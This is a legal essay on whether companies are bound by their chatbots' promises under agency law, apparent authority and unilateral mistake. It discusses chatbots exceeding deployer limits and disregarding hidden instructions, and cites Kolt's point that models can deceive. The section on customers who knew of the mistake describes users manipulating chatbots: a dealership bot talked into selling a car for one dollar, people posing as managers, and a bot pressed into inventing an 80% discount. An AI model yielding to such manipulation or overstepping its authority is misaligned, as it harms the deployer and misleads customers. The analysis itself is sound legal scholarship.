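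American courts usually take the rules of agency from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 summary of the common law. It defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the principal, agrees that another person, the legal agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the legal agent consents to do so. Under section 1.04, a person is an individual, a government body, or an organization or other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. The comment on that section explicitly rules out computer programs as principals or legal agents, as Powell notes in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* (2020). It treats programs, like animals and inanimate objects, as instruments of the people who use them.

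Deborah DeMott, who led the drafting of the Restatement, took the same position in her 2006 article *Agency Law in Cyberspace*, which compares an electronic agent to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine. Being a legal agent takes little intelligence. A child with minimal ability can be one, and can even bind an adult principal to a contract that would not bind the child. A ship cannot be an agent, although maritime law sometimes makes ships themselves liable, because for the purposes of agency a ship does not appoint or control anyone. A very capable language model is in the same position as a ship, and would remain so however capable it became, unless the law made it a person.

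The Restatement describes programs as instruments "at present", and Powell relies on that qualification to argue that autonomous systems should be treated differently. He argues that the drafters were thinking of automated programs, which follow fixed instructions in predictable settings, whereas autonomous systems can respond to events nobody anticipated. The distinction is a reasonable description of the technology, but the Restatement's test is the capacity to hold rights and owe duties, which autonomous systems also lack.

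### Borrowing from agency law anyway

Several scholars accept the obstacle, or would remove it, and still use agency law. Samir Chopra and Laurence White argued in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011) that sufficiently sophisticated programs should be treated as the legal agents of their users. In their view, this would mainly protect people, both users and the third parties who deal with the programs, by giving them a well-developed body of law to rely on.

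Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin (2024) describe AI systems as "risky agents without intentions". They propose that the law either ascribe intentions to these systems or judge their conduct against an objective standard. A court applying an objective standard could compare a chatbot's answer about refunds with what a reasonable employee would have said, and would not need to ask what the chatbot meant.

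Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2026) uses agency law mainly to identify problems, one of which is that instructions always leave gaps. A user who tells an AI agent to turn USD 100,000 into USD 1 million on a retail platform has not said which platform to use, what to sell or how to market it. The Restatement requires a human legal agent in that position to interpret the principal's wishes reasonably, and sometimes to ask. Kolt suggests that developers could train AI agents to treat their instructions as similarly uncertain and ask for clarification. In the refund example, a shop that had only told its chatbot to keep customers happy would struggle to show that CAD 400 was outside the chatbot's authority. An explicit limit of CAD 50 would leave much less room for argument.

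Kolt also disputes DeMott's comparison with a fax machine, at least on honesty, because language models can withhold information and deceive people. That is a good reason to regulate them differently from office equipment, but not necessarily a reason to relieve the company that uses them of responsibility, since a tool that can mislead customers calls for more care from its user.

In *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), computer scientist Mark Riedl and law professor Deven Desai compare their fields' ideas of an agent. They liken actual authority to a specification, the description of what a program is supposed to do. They liken the authority that the law implies to fill gaps to value alignment, which is training that leads a model to act in line with human values when its instructions don't cover a situation. They stress that software agents differ from human agents because software never agreed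 to serve anyone and does not fear penalties. They also describe the Air Canada chatbot as an example of the "errant tool problem", a label consistent with DeMott's view.

Desai and Riedl went further the next year in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2026), where they reject the direct application of agency law and instead treat it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent. Much of the prevention would come from application programming interfaces, the fixed sets of requests that one program accepts from another. A refund limit built into an interface is more dependable than a threat to punish a disobedient employee, but it blocks only the payment, and the AI agent can still promise a larger refund. Desai and Riedl mention a businessman whose AI tools sometimes misquoted prices to customers. He honored the quotes and kept testing the software, which is sensible when the errors are small.

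Inyoung Cheong's position paper *Agents Aren't Agents* is more critical of the analogy. Agency law developed to restrain human self-interest, and liability works on people because they have money, reputations and freedom to lose. A model has none of these, and it has no single master, because the company that trains it, the company that hosts it, the developer who writes its instructions and the user all influence what it does. Calling it an agent may mislead consumers into thinking it owes them loyalty. The paper concludes that if anyone is the legal agent, it must be the company providing the service, which would take full responsibility for what the AI system does.

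These are strong objections to treating a personal assistant as its user's legal agent, but a company's chatbot is a simpler case. The paper gives the example of a traveler who asks Alaska Airlines' AI agent to book a flight for under USD 300, and classes the traveler as at most a third party. There is little doubt that the airline would be the principal, since its name is on the service, and the customer is not asking for loyalty. The remaining objections are that the software cannot consent and cannot pay. A customer has little reason to care about its consent, but its inability to pay is a bigger problem.

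### Software as a legal person

The law already treats companies as persons, so the proposal to make software a person is less strange than it sounds. In a 1992 article that Kolt calls seminal, Lawrence Solum asked whether an AI system could become a legal person. Powell would recognize autonomous systems as persons directly, on the moral ground that they act autonomously. As a second-best solution, he adopts Shawn Bayern's scheme, in which an autonomous system controls a limited liability company that has no human members. The company is the legal person. Powell concedes that state legislatures could block such arrangements by amending their company statutes.

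Giving software legal personality would remove the Restatement's main objection, since a legal person can be an agent. If the shop had authorized its chatbot to promise CAD 400, the shop would still owe the money, as it would if a human employee had made the promise. If the promise was unauthorized and the customer had no good reason to think otherwise, the shop might not owe it. The customer would then have to sue the chatbot, which has no wages, savings or property. *Agents Aren't Agents* makes the same point about liability generally, and argues that AI systems would be unfit to be legal agents even if the law made them persons.

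Legislators could require every deployer to give its chatbot a fund or insure it. The customer could then collect, but only up to the amount set aside or insured, and the deployer would still pay through the fund or the premiums. Customers would be no better off than under the tool view, where the shop itself owes the whole sum, and companies would gain a limit on their losses. Legal personality might be useful for a system that nobody owns or controls. But a shop's chatbot has an obvious owner, which is probably why Air Canada's apparent suggestion that its chatbot was responsible for itself found so little sympathy.

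### What the choice changes

Under the tool view, the limit of CAD 50 is merely a setting on the shop's equipment. Limits of authority therefore seem not to apply, because nobody holds any authority to limit. Employers are not usually liable for a wrong that an employee commits on a "frolic" (a venture of the employee's own), but DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program is comparable to such an employee, even if it fails in a way that neither its designer nor its user anticipated. The shop cannot use its private instruction to the chatbot as a defense, but it can still argue that the message was not a serious promise, that the customer never accepted it, or that the customer knew it was a mistake. These defenses all depend on what the customer saw or knew.

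Under the agency view, the shop can also argue that the chatbot had actual authority to promise only up to CAD 50, so the customer must prove apparent authority for the rest. In many cases this would make no difference, because a shop that puts a chatbot on its refunds page has given customers a reason to believe what the chatbot says about refunds. But suppose the shop had presented the chatbot only as a guide to its opening hours. A promise of CAD 400 would still be the shop's own message under the tool view, while the customer might well lose under the agency view.

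If a human employee made the promise, a customer who loses that argument has another remedy. At common law, someone who claims to act for a principal without authority is usually liable to the third party for the resulting loss. The legal agent may also have to compensate the principal. In Riedl and Desai's example, a legal agent who is allowed to spend up to USD 100 on a courier spends USD 150 and has to pay the extra USD 50. Software can pay neither the customer nor the shop. Applying agency law to chatbots without changes would therefore let companies argue that the chatbot exceeded its authority, but leave customers without a legal agent to sue. To use the analogy fairly, a court should disregard any limit that the customer could not have discovered.

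Agency law can also favor the customer, because it treats what a legal agent knows as known to the principal. Suppose Bockhorst had told a chatbot about his accident instead of Dame, and State Farm had then reinstated the policy without any employee reading the conversation. If the chatbot counted as a legal agent, State Farm would arguably have known about the accident and waived its right to refuse cover. Kolt observes, however, that it is unclear how anyone would establish what an AI agent "knows". Under the tool view, State Farm would have had a record of the accident on its computers but no employee who knew of it. Bockhorst could still have cited the Tenth Circuit's rule that a company is taken to know what a prudent person would have discovered by asking, but he would have needed to persuade the judges that a prudent insurer reads its chatbot's conversations before reinstating a policy.

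## When does apparent authority bind a company to what its chatbot says?

If a court treated a chatbot like a legal agent, a shop might owe a customer a large refund that its chatbot had promised, even if the shop had forbidden such promises. The customer would have to prove apparent authority. None of the four chatbot rulings from 2024 to 2026 used the doctrine, so lawyers have to reason from cases about human legal agents, many of them bank managers and company directors.

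### The elements

Section 2.03 of the Restatement, in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), defines apparent authority as a power to affect a principal's legal relations with third parties. Applied to a chatbot and its deployer, the definition has four elements:

- The deployer made a manifestation, meaning that it said or did something that conveyed to others that the chatbot could act for it.
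- The customer believed that the chatbot had authority to act for the deployer in the matter.
- That belief was reasonable.
- The belief is traceable to the deployer's manifestation, and not merely to something the chatbot said.

English courts often call apparent authority "ostensible authority". They usually start from *Freeman & Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), in which a director of a property company acted as its managing director, although the company had never appointed him to the post, and hired a firm of architects. The Court of Appeal held the company to the contract because the other directors knew he was acting as managing director and had allowed it.

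Lord Justice Diplock set four conditions in that case, which the High Court restated in *Stavrinides v Bank of Cyprus* (2019). Someone must have represented to the outsider that the legal agent had authority to make that kind of contract. That person must have had actual authority to manage the company's business, generally or in the area the contract concerns. The outsider must have relied on the representation in making the contract. The company's constitution must not have deprived it of the capacity to make such a contract, though this last condition is rarely disputed.

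The English test requires reliance, while the Restatement requires only a reasonable belief that the chatbot has authority. The difference doesn't matter when a customer orders goods on the chatbot's terms, because placing the order counts as reliance. It could matter when the chatbot offers a goodwill refund of CAD 400 to someone who has already bought a coat. That customer may believe the chatbot has authority without having acted on that belief, and would also struggle to show consideration for the promise.

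Diplock's condition about who made the representation is easy to meet when the manager in charge of the website launches a chatbot, but harder when a junior employee connects one to the company's messaging account without telling anyone. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, think that most organizations already use AI agents that nobody approved. A customer who dealt with the junior employee's chatbot could still argue that the managers who gave the employee control of the account had represented that messages from it were genuine.

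### Actual authority, estoppel and ratification

Actual authority depends on what the legal agent reasonably believes the principal wants. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that apparent authority also requires a reasonable belief traceable to the principal, but the belief is the third party's rather than the agent's. This makes apparent authority easier to apply to a chatbot, because a court can examine the customer's belief in the ordinary way. Nobody knows how to establish what a chatbot reasonably believes, so a court looking for actual authority would have to use the deployer's settings and instructions instead.

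Estoppel, in section 2.05 of the Restatement, applies to a company that made no manifestation of its chatbot's authority but is still to blame for a customer's belief in that authority. The company must have caused the belief intentionally or carelessly, or have known of it and failed to take reasonable steps to correct it. Suppose a shop presents its chatbot only as a guide to opening hours. On Monday it learns that the chatbot has been promising refunds, but leaves it running until Friday. A customer who buys something on Thursday because of such a promise could rely on estoppel, but only if they have changed their position in a way that would cause them a loss if the shop backed out.

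The division is less clear in practice. English judges describe apparent authority as a kind of estoppel. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction, *Apparent Agency*, requires the plaintiff to have relied on the principal's conduct to their detriment, which section 2.03 does not. American customers would therefore be wise to keep evidence of what they did after reading the chatbot's message.

A principal ratifies an unauthorized act by knowingly adopting it afterwards. Patel (2026), in *Law Of Agency And AI Agent*, gives the example of an AI agent that buys shares without permission for a user who then knowingly keeps the benefit. She warns that relying heavily on ratification would leave everyone unsure whether a transaction was binding until the principal accepted or rejected it. Ratification is of little use to a customer whom the company has already refused, because a company that promptly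 rejects the promise and returns any money has not ratified it.

When BMW Toronto reinstated Quinn's offer, it in effect made Giacomelli a new one. The decision resembles ratification, but Giacomelli had probably never accepted the original offer, so there was no contract to ratify. A chatbot also could not ratify its own promise by confirming it in a second message. In the Privy Council's *East Asia Company Ltd v PT Satria Tirtatama Energindo* (2019), two directors voted at a board meeting to approve a sale that one of them had signed without authority. The judges refused to treat the vote as ratification because both men stood to gain from the sale and had not disclosed their interest.

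Apparent authority can bind a principal even without actual authority or ratification. Maitland Chambers' *Racing UK Ltd v Doncaster Racecourse Ltd* describes an English dispute in which a racecourse company's chief executive signed an agreement without actual authority to commit the local council, and the council never ratified it. The agreement still bound the council because the council's conduct had represented that he had authority to sign.

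### Which acts of the company count

Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that existing doctrine already covers customer service chatbots. She points to their branded interfaces, their official roles and the assurances they give in conversation. The company creates the interface and assigns the role, but the assurances are the chatbot's own words and need separate treatment. The company's own acts also vary a good deal in how much authority they convey.

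A logo on the chat window is enough to connect the chatbot with the company, but it is almost no evidence of what the chatbot may promise, since the company puts the same logo on its receipts and parking signs.

A human first name may strengthen the case for apparent authority. A customer who thinks Quinn is a person will assume Quinn has the powers of a dealership employee, and that assumption is traceable to the dealer if the dealer chose the name and did not mention AI. However, a name does not show an employee's rank, so the customer still needs some reason to think Quinn sets prices rather than just booking appointments.

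The role a company gives its chatbot is usually the most important manifestation of authority. In *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas* (1986), the House of Lords said that apparent authority commonly arises when the principal places someone in a position that outsiders generally regard as carrying authority for that kind of transaction. A chatbot labelled "Returns" is in such a position for returns, as is a sales chatbot beside the "Buy now" button, at least for the prices of the goods on that page.

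Outsiders have a settled idea of what a branch manager is authorized to do, but perhaps not of what a chatbot is. A court could compare the chatbot with a human employee in the same role, or with other companies' chatbots. The comparison with an employee generally favors the customer. The comparison with other chatbots will favor customers more over time, because the law firm Baker McKenzie already gives an AI agent that handles complaints and issues refunds by itself as a standard example. If such systems become normal, a company that doesn't let its chatbot give refunds will find it harder to argue that customers should have known that.

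If a company lets an agent issue something that takes effect, such as an insurance cover note, that is also strong evidence of apparent authority. In *Berryere v. Fireman's Fund*, a Canadian case from 1965, an insurance agent told a motorist that the insurer would have to approve his application. The agent later said, wrongly, that it had, and gave him a temporary cover note. The motorist then injured someone in an accident. A majority of the Manitoba Court of Appeal held the insurer to the policy, largely because it had supplied the agent with cover notes and wide powers to issue them. When the House of Lords later discussed the case, it thought there was much force in the dissent but accepted that the decision might be right on its facts.

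A discount code that the checkout accepts, or a booking reference that the airline's system recognizes, resembles one of those cover notes because the company gave the chatbot the means to produce it. Hinojosa describes a small British business whose chatbot invented a code for 80% off after long persuasion by a customer. The ordering system rejected the code. It looked official, but the business had not equipped the chatbot to issue it, so it was no better evidence of authority than anything else the chatbot wrote.

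A company's past conduct can also help establish apparent authority. If a shop has paid three refunds that its chatbot promised to a customer, that customer has reason to believe the fourth promise. Refunds to other customers do not help a customer who had never heard of them. In the Armagas dispute, the agent had twice made contracts beyond his usual powers with his employer's approval, but the buyers could not rely on this because they had not known about it.

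Technical permissions are the least visible of the company's acts. The deployer may have given the chatbot credentials that let it pay refunds of up to CAD 500, and Baker McKenzie lists permissions, credentials and system access among the facts that bear on authority. These are good evidence of actual authority, but they create apparent authority only if the customer can see their effects, because nobody can rely on a setting they don't know about. Blycha and colleagues point out that when AI agents deal with each other, current protocols can establish that a system has technical permission to act, but not under what legal authority it acts or who is responsible for it.

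### Can a chatbot vouch for its own authority?

An agent generally cannot create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. The leading English case is Armagas, which began with a plan to sell a gas carrier. Two Danish shipowners were willing to buy the ship from Mundogas, a shipping and trading company, if Mundogas would charter it back for three years. Harald Magelssen, Mundogas's vice-president for transportation, had authority to agree to the sale but not to the charter. He and the broker secretly conspired to pretend that he had authority for both. The broker told the buyers that Magelssen had obtained specific approval for the charter, and on 19 June 1980 Magelssen signed a three-year charter at a minimum of USD 350,000 a month.

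Freight rates then collapsed. In April 1982 Mundogas returned the ship at the end of what it believed was a twelve-month charter, and the buyers' company, Armagas, sued for breach of the longer one. The trial judge found for Armagas. He accepted that Magelssen had no apparent authority to agree to such a charter, but thought his senior post gave him apparent authority to report that Mundogas had approved it.

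The Court of Appeal and the House of Lords disagreed with the trial judge. The buyers knew that Magelssen's post did not carry authority for a three-year charter, and the only evidence of special approval came from him and the broker. Lord Keith held that the buyers needed a representation from Mundogas's responsible management, and that no representation by Magelssen himself could help them. Oddly, under the trial judge's approach, a legal agent who falsely claimed authority at the outset would not bind the principal, but one who falsely claimed to have gone away and obtained it would.

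For the same reason, a chatbot's statement, "I am authorized to offer you 80% off," adds nothing to the customer's case. The company's own acts must suggest that the chatbot can give discounts, and the chatbot's statement cannot substitute for them. Hinojosa's argument is therefore weakest where she includes conversational assurances, though a customer may reply that the company chose software that talks this way and put it in a position to do so.

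### When a report of approval is enough

The rule in Armagas has an important limit. In *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank* (1993), the manager in charge of the bank's Manchester branch told a customer that he needed head office's approval for a credit facility. He later sent a letter setting out the terms, and the customer accepted them, but head office had not approved anything. Magrath (1993), in *Law Report*, records that the Court of Appeal still held the bank to the contract. The manager had no apparent authority to approve the facility, but he did have apparent authority to communicate head office's approval. Lord Justice Steyn thought that any other answer would defeat the parties' reasonable expectations and ignore how banks negotiate with customers.

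The decision looks hard to reconcile with *Armagas*, and *The Apparent Authority of the Unauthorised Agent* (2014), a journal note, calls it controversial. But in the Privy Council's *Kelly v Fraser* (2012), Lord Sumption explained how the two fit together. A legal agent never acquires authority merely by claiming it. However, a company can have senior people make decisions and junior people announce them, and an outsider may then rely on the announcement. Magelssen claimed power to do one exceptional thing that the buyers knew was outside his job, while the bank manager was doing a normal part of his. Peter Watts, an agency lawyer writing for the Oxford Law Blogs, accepts Lord Sumption's conclusion about legal agents who only communicate decisions.

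In Kelly, Michael Fraser, the chief executive of a Jamaican insurer, moved about J$14.7 million from his old pension scheme into his new employer's. The trustees had to approve the transfer but never heard of it. The head of the employee benefits division wrote to Fraser that the money had arrived and that the scheme had invested it. When the scheme closed with a surplus, the trustees tried to exclude the transferred money when calculating Fraser's share, which would have reduced it from about J$6.8 million to J$0.87 million. The Privy Council held that the letter implied that all necessary approvals were in place, and that writing such letters was part of the division's job. The letter bound the trustees, provided Fraser could prove he had relied on it.

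Most customer service chatbots resemble the benefits division more than the trustees. Companies install them to announce refund policy, not to decide it, and customers do not think that they decide it. When a chatbot on a returns page writes "your refund has been approved," it is reporting the kind of decision that returns staff normally report. The customer's argument would be weaker if the message concerned something the chatbot had no role in announcing, such as an offer of employment.

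The remedy may differ, however. The High Court in *Stavrinides* called this narrower power "conduit authority" and thought that someone who relies on it can generally claim only reliance losses, the amount needed to undo the harm caused by believing the message. Someone who relies on apparent authority to make the contract itself can enforce the contract or claim the expectation measure, the value of having the promise kept. First Energy got its contract because the letter was an offer that it could accept. A chatbot that conveys an offer from the company may therefore create a contract, while one that merely reports an internal approval may leave the customer with a smaller claim. In *Kelly*, though, Lord Sumption wrote that in cases of estoppel the customer's detriment does not ordinarily measure the relief, so courts may not always limit the customer to reliance losses.

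### Why a secret instruction does not protect the company

Deployers usually give a language model hidden instructions before each conversation, such as "never offer discounts". That instruction limits the chatbot's actual authority, since it is the best evidence of what the deployer wanted. It does not affect apparent authority, which arises between the company and the customer, because the customer has seen only a sales chatbot on the company's website and not the instruction.

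Section 2.06 of the Restatement goes further by covering principals whose existence the third party did not know about. Such a principal cannot use private limits to reduce a legal agent's authority below what a third party would reasonably have expected had the principal been disclosed. Section 3.11 similarly protects third parties after a legal agent's authority is withdrawn. If on Tuesday night a shop removes its chatbot's power to give discounts, a regular customer may still rely on a discount the chatbot offers on Wednesday, as long as it is reasonable to believe it still has that power.

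The chatbot's failure to follow its instructions would also not help the company. In *Stavrinides*, the High Court accepted that apparent authority can bind a company even where its employee acted fraudulently and forged the document. If deliberate fraud by a legal agent is no defence, a chatbot's unexplained failure to follow instructions should not be one either. This is justified because the company chose the chatbot, wrote its instructions and can test whether it follows them, while the customer can do none of this.

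The protection ends once the customer knows of the limit. Suppose the chatbot writes, "I'm not allowed to give discounts, but I'll make an exception for you." The customer now knows that the company has withheld that power, and the only support for the exception is the chatbot's own claim to authority, as with Magelssen. If the chatbot instead writes that it has checked with the sales manager, who has agreed, the customer can cite First Energy. The success of that argument would depend on whether the company normally uses its chatbot to pass on such decisions.

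Courts disagree about whether a customer can rely on apparent authority if they did not know of the limit but should have suspected one. Hong Kong's Court of Final Appeal held in *Akai v Kasikornbank* that outsiders may rely on it unless their belief is dishonest or irrational, and several English judges followed that decision. The Privy Council rejected this approach in *East Asia*, holding that an outsider with reason to doubt a legal agent's authority must make the inquiries a reasonable person would make. According to a banking law article, *Tacking fraud a duty of inquiry or a duty if on inquiry* (2026), the English Court of Appeal has confirmed that the need to inquire arises only where there is reason to believe that authority is lacking.

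An honest but credulous customer would do better under the Hong Kong rule. Under the *East Asia* rule, a customer still need not question a chatbot's 10% discount, because nothing about it is suspicious. The result may differ if the company publishes a limit on the chatbot's authority. In isurv's *Overbrooke Estates Ltd v Glencombe Properties Ltd*, for example, the auction catalog stated that the auctioneers had no authority to make representations about the property. Whether a similar notice beside a chat window would work depends on the rules for disclaimers.

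### Four promises

The doctrine gives clearer answers when applied to particular promises, and a different element tends to decide each one.

A support chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat, when the shop's rule is 30. By putting the chatbot on its help page, the shop told customers that they could learn its rules there, and this manifestation decides the case in her favor. The chatbot's lack of power to change the deadline does not matter, because it only purported to report it, like the benefits division in *Kelly*. A 60-day period is also common enough to raise no suspicion. English courts use apparent authority to hold companies to statements as well as contracts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal finds PSP liable for deceitful representations made by agent* reports a 2025 example involving a payment company. If the customer asked before buying,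 she can argue that the 60 days became a term of the sale. If she asked afterwards, her best argument is that she lost the chance to return the coat in time, a kind of detriment that Lord Sumption described as perhaps the most common.

A used-car price is less certain, and the customer's actual belief is likely to be decisive. Suppose a dealer's sales chatbot quotes CAD 18,500 for a hatchback the dealer meant to sell for CAD 19,800. The dealer has given the chatbot a sales role, and the price is plausible. But people who buy used cars often expect a salesperson to "check with the manager", so this customer may have thought the figure still needed confirmation. If so, he did not believe the chatbot could commit the dealer, and it had no apparent authority to do so. A message saying "this is our final price, pay the deposit here", with a working link, would largely remove the doubt. Quinn's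 texts were ambiguous on this point.

Suppose a lender's support chatbot tells a borrower who has complained about charges that it has canceled the CAD 40,000 she still owes. She may sincerely believe it, and the lender did deploy the chatbot to discuss accounts, but she may struggle to show that her belief was reasonable. In *Stavrinides*, a relationship manager at a London branch of a Cypriot bank signed a letter accepting GBP 1.65 million in full settlement of six accounts, which would have written off the remaining debt of about GBP 3 million. That was 300 times what the bank's most senior manager in Britain could approve alone. The customer could not have been expected to know the bank's internal limits, but some warning signs were visible to outsiders. The bank normally announced its lending decisions in formal letters signed by two managers, and it had no commercial reason to give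 up so much secured debt. The court found that the letter was a false record. Sidley's *English High Court Confirms High Bar for Reliance on Apparent Authority* (2019) treats the judgment as a warning to anyone who wants to rely on apparent authority.

The borrower with the CAD 40,000 loan would face the same objection. Lenders rarely give up such sums in a chat window, and a reasonable person would ask for written confirmation from someone other than the chatbot, which she could easily do. A promise to waive a CAD 15 late fee would probably be treated differently, because support staff waive small fees every day. A customer's belief stops being reasonable somewhere between the two sums, but no court has said where. The borrower would also have to show consideration, because at common law a promise to forgive part of a debt is not usually binding unless the debtor gives something in return.

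The last example is a general assistant that promises compensation, like the Hangzhou app that promised 100,000 yuan for a wrong answer. The user's claim would fail on traceability because any belief in the promise came entirely from the chatbot's words. The company had presented the app as a source of information on any subject, and nothing the company said or did suggested that the app could settle claims or make bets for it. The same user would have a much stronger claim to a CAD 200 voucher that an airline's chatbot offered for a canceled flight, if the airline had assigned the chatbot to handle such complaints.

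### Does apparent authority require a person?

The obvious objection is that a legal agent must be a person under the Restatement, and a chatbot is not one. Section 2.03 is slightly broader, because it extends apparent authority to an "agent or other actor". But those words most naturally cover people who are not legal agents, such as a former employee who still has a company badge, so they are a weak basis for including software.

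One reply is to apply the doctrine by analogy. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm, describes Lauren Scholz's proposal to treat algorithms as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them. A court would use the rules on authority to decide what the company owes, without treating the software as a person or giving it duties of its own. Dalley's *A Theory of Agency Law*, though written about human agents, offers a reason to do so. It argues that agency law lets principals act through others but also ensures that they do not escape the consequences of their choices by doing so. A company that replaces its returns staff with a chatbot has made such a choice, and its customers have the same reasons as before to trust the returns desk. The analogy works better for apparent authority than for most of agency law, because none of its four elements depends on the chatbot's state of mind,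 consent or ability to pay.

The alternative is to drop the doctrine and attribute the chatbot's messages directly to the company. The tribunal in *Moffatt* did this, and UNCITRAL's model law would do it by statute. Gilbert + Tobin describes a version proposed by the scholar Oliver, in which a company that sets up an AI program to make contracts thereby makes an open offer to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. This spares judges from asking what the program intended or believed. *The impact of agentic AI on English contract law* (Holder and McDonald, 2026) lists Oliver among the critics who consider agency law a poor foundation for governing AI. The paper itself describes current English law as a mix of the two approaches, which attributes contracts made by an AI system to the deployer on the principles of *Freeman & Lockyer* while treating the system as an instrument.

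The open offer theory goes too far as it stands. Very few shops that install a chatbot mean to accept whatever terms it produces, and few customers would think they do. Gilbert + Tobin asks whether the theory would amount to a blank check. To avoid that, a court would have to limit the open offer to terms that a reasonable customer would think the company was willing to accept. It would look at the chatbot's role, the company's past conduct and how unusual the promise was, which are the same facts that decide apparent authority.

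The choice between analogy and attribution therefore matters less than the literature suggests when a chatbot keeps roughly to its role. It still matters when the chatbot strays, as when one meant to give opening hours promises a refund. If the shop loses the argument about authority in such a case, it would most likely argue instead that the customer knew, or should have known, that something had gone wrong.

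## What if the customer knew, or should have known, that the chatbot was wrong?

In December 2023, a website visitor persuaded the chatbot of Chevrolet of Watsonville, a California car dealership, to accept one dollar for a 2024 Chevrolet Tahoe. According to the AI Incident Database's *Chevrolet of Watsonville*, the visitor had first got the chatbot, which ran on ChatGPT, to agree with anything a customer wrote. The chatbot called the deal "a legally binding offer" with "no takesies backsies". Futurism's *Wheeling and Dealing* reports that screenshots of the chatbot writing computer code had already spread widely, and that many people then joined in. According to The Decoder, some users got very low prices by posing as the dealership's manager. The dealer withdrew the one-dollar offer and, as Motor1's *We Tried To Buy A $1 Ford Bronco From AI Chatbots* reports, soon removed the chatbot.

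The British customer whose chatbot discount reached 80% went further and placed an order. Hinojosa's source is an anonymous Reddit post of 6 February 2026, apparently written from the seller's side, so the story is unconfirmed and lacks the customer's version. According to the post, the customer spent about an hour persuading the chatbot to create a discount and keep raising it. When the ordering system rejected the resulting code, the customer paid a deposit on an order worth more than GBP 8,000 and typed the code into the comments. The owner refunded the deposit and canceled the order.

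Both customers had to work to get the chatbot to say what they wanted, so both had reason to doubt that the company would stand by it. Under the common law doctrine of unilateral mistake, one party's error may undo a contract if the other party knew of it. The Tahoe buyer would probably lose even without this doctrine, because no reasonable person would think that a dealer was seriously offering a new car for one dollar, and without a serious offer there is no contract. The discount case is less clear because shops do occasionally sell stock at 80% off, so the result would depend much more on what the customer knew.

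### The mispriced printers

The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Chwee Kin Keong and Others v Digilandmall.com Pte Ltd* (2005) shows how judges work out what an online buyer knew. On 8 January 2003, an employee of a company related to Digilandmall, an online shop, accidentally changed the price of a Hewlett Packard laser printer from SGD 3,854 to SGD 66 while working on a training template. Nobody at the shop noticed until a customer asked about the price on the morning of 13 January. By then 784 people had ordered 4,086 printers. Six friends had ordered 1,606 of them during the night, as the Singapore High Court (2004) recorded at trial. The friends had agreed to pay about SGD 6 million less than the list price. The shop refused to deliver, and the six sued.

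The buyers said they had simply seen a bargain, but the judges did not believe them. One buyer had heard from a friend that the price was probably wrong, and he later emailed 54 people that he did not know whether it was an error. Another had looked up the normal price, about USD 2,000, before ordering 760 printers. A third telephoned the shop later that day to confirm his orders. His lawyer presented the call as diligence, but the judges thought it showed that he had doubted the price all along. They accepted that seeking a profit does not prove knowledge of a mistake, but they took the profit motive into account along with the buyers' haste.

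The Singapore Court of Appeal held that a contract is void, meaning it never existed, if the buyer actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term such as the price. A buyer who ignores an obvious error counts as knowing about it. If the buyer did not notice an error that a reasonable buyer would have noticed, the contract survives at common law. A court may still set it aside under equity, a body of rules that lets judges relieve people of unfair results, but only if the buyer also acted improperly, for example by suspecting a mistake and deliberately keeping quiet.

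The trial judge thought a contract was void even if the buyer only should have known about the mistake. The appeal judges disagreed, partly to protect outsiders. If the sale was void, someone who had innocently bought one of the printers from the six friends would have no right to it. A court that sets a sale aside in equity can consider that person's position.

The shop did not lose the defense by being careless, though a court may consider carelessness when it applies equity. A company could therefore plead unilateral mistake even if it had never tested its chatbot.

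Courts elsewhere take different approaches to a buyer who should have known of the mistake but didn't. In British Columbia, the Court of Appeal has set a contract aside where one party knew or ought to have known of the other's mistake about a material term and enforcing the contract would have been unconscionable. English courts doubt that equity has any role in such cases. An honest but inattentive customer is therefore most likely to be able to enforce the contract in England and least likely in Canada.

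A company whose chatbot has misquoted a price has better evidence of what the customer knew than Digilandmall did, because it has a record of the whole conversation. A 10% discount offered after one question doesn't suggest that the customer knew of a mistake. An hour of pressure is stronger evidence, but customers are allowed to haggle, and this one may have believed that persistence had worked. The rejected code counts more heavily against the British customer, since it was a sign that the shop's own system did not recognize the discount. But the customer put the code where the seller was bound to see it, which people taking advantage of a mistake don't usually do.

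### Whose knowledge counts when software makes the deal?

Digilandmall's buyers saw the price when they ordered, but in the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), computers made the contracts on both sides and no human knew about them until afterwards. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange and also placed about 98% of the orders that kept its market supplied. On 13 April 2017 it changed some passwords but forgot to update the program that placed those orders. Over the next six days the available orders ran down. Quoine's system then wrongly classified two customers who had borrowed Ether, a cryptocurrency, as at risk of being unable to repay it, and automatically bought Ether for them at the best price available.

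The best price came from B2C2, a trading company. Its program normally calculated prices from other people's orders. One of B2C2's directors, Maxime Boonen, had given the program a fallback price of 10 Bitcoin per Ether for when there were too few orders. The market rate was about 0.04. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 Ether for 3,092 Bitcoin, when the market value was about 12 Bitcoin. Quoine canceled the trades the next day, although its terms said a completed order was irreversible. B2C2 sued, and Quoine argued that the trades were void for unilateral mistake.

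Four of the five judges sided with B2C2 on this point, holding that the two customers had made no mistake about the terms of the trades, because both programs had set the prices exactly as designed. The customers had only assumed, wrongly, that the exchange would work properly. English judges had distinguished terms from assumptions in 1871, in a case about a racehorse trainer who bought new oats believing they were old. If the seller had not promised old oats, the trainer was bound, even if the seller knew he thought they were old. By the same reasoning, a car dealer has no defense of unilateral mistake if its valuer overestimates a car's value and its chatbot correctly passes on the figure.

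The majority also considered what B2C2 had known, in case there had been a relevant mistake. Both programs were deterministic, meaning the same input always produced the same output, so the judges thought they could infer what B2C2's programmer, Boonen, had in mind from what his program did. They therefore looked at what Boonen knew from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. They included the later period so that nobody could discover a mistake after writing a program and safely leave it running to profit from the mistake.

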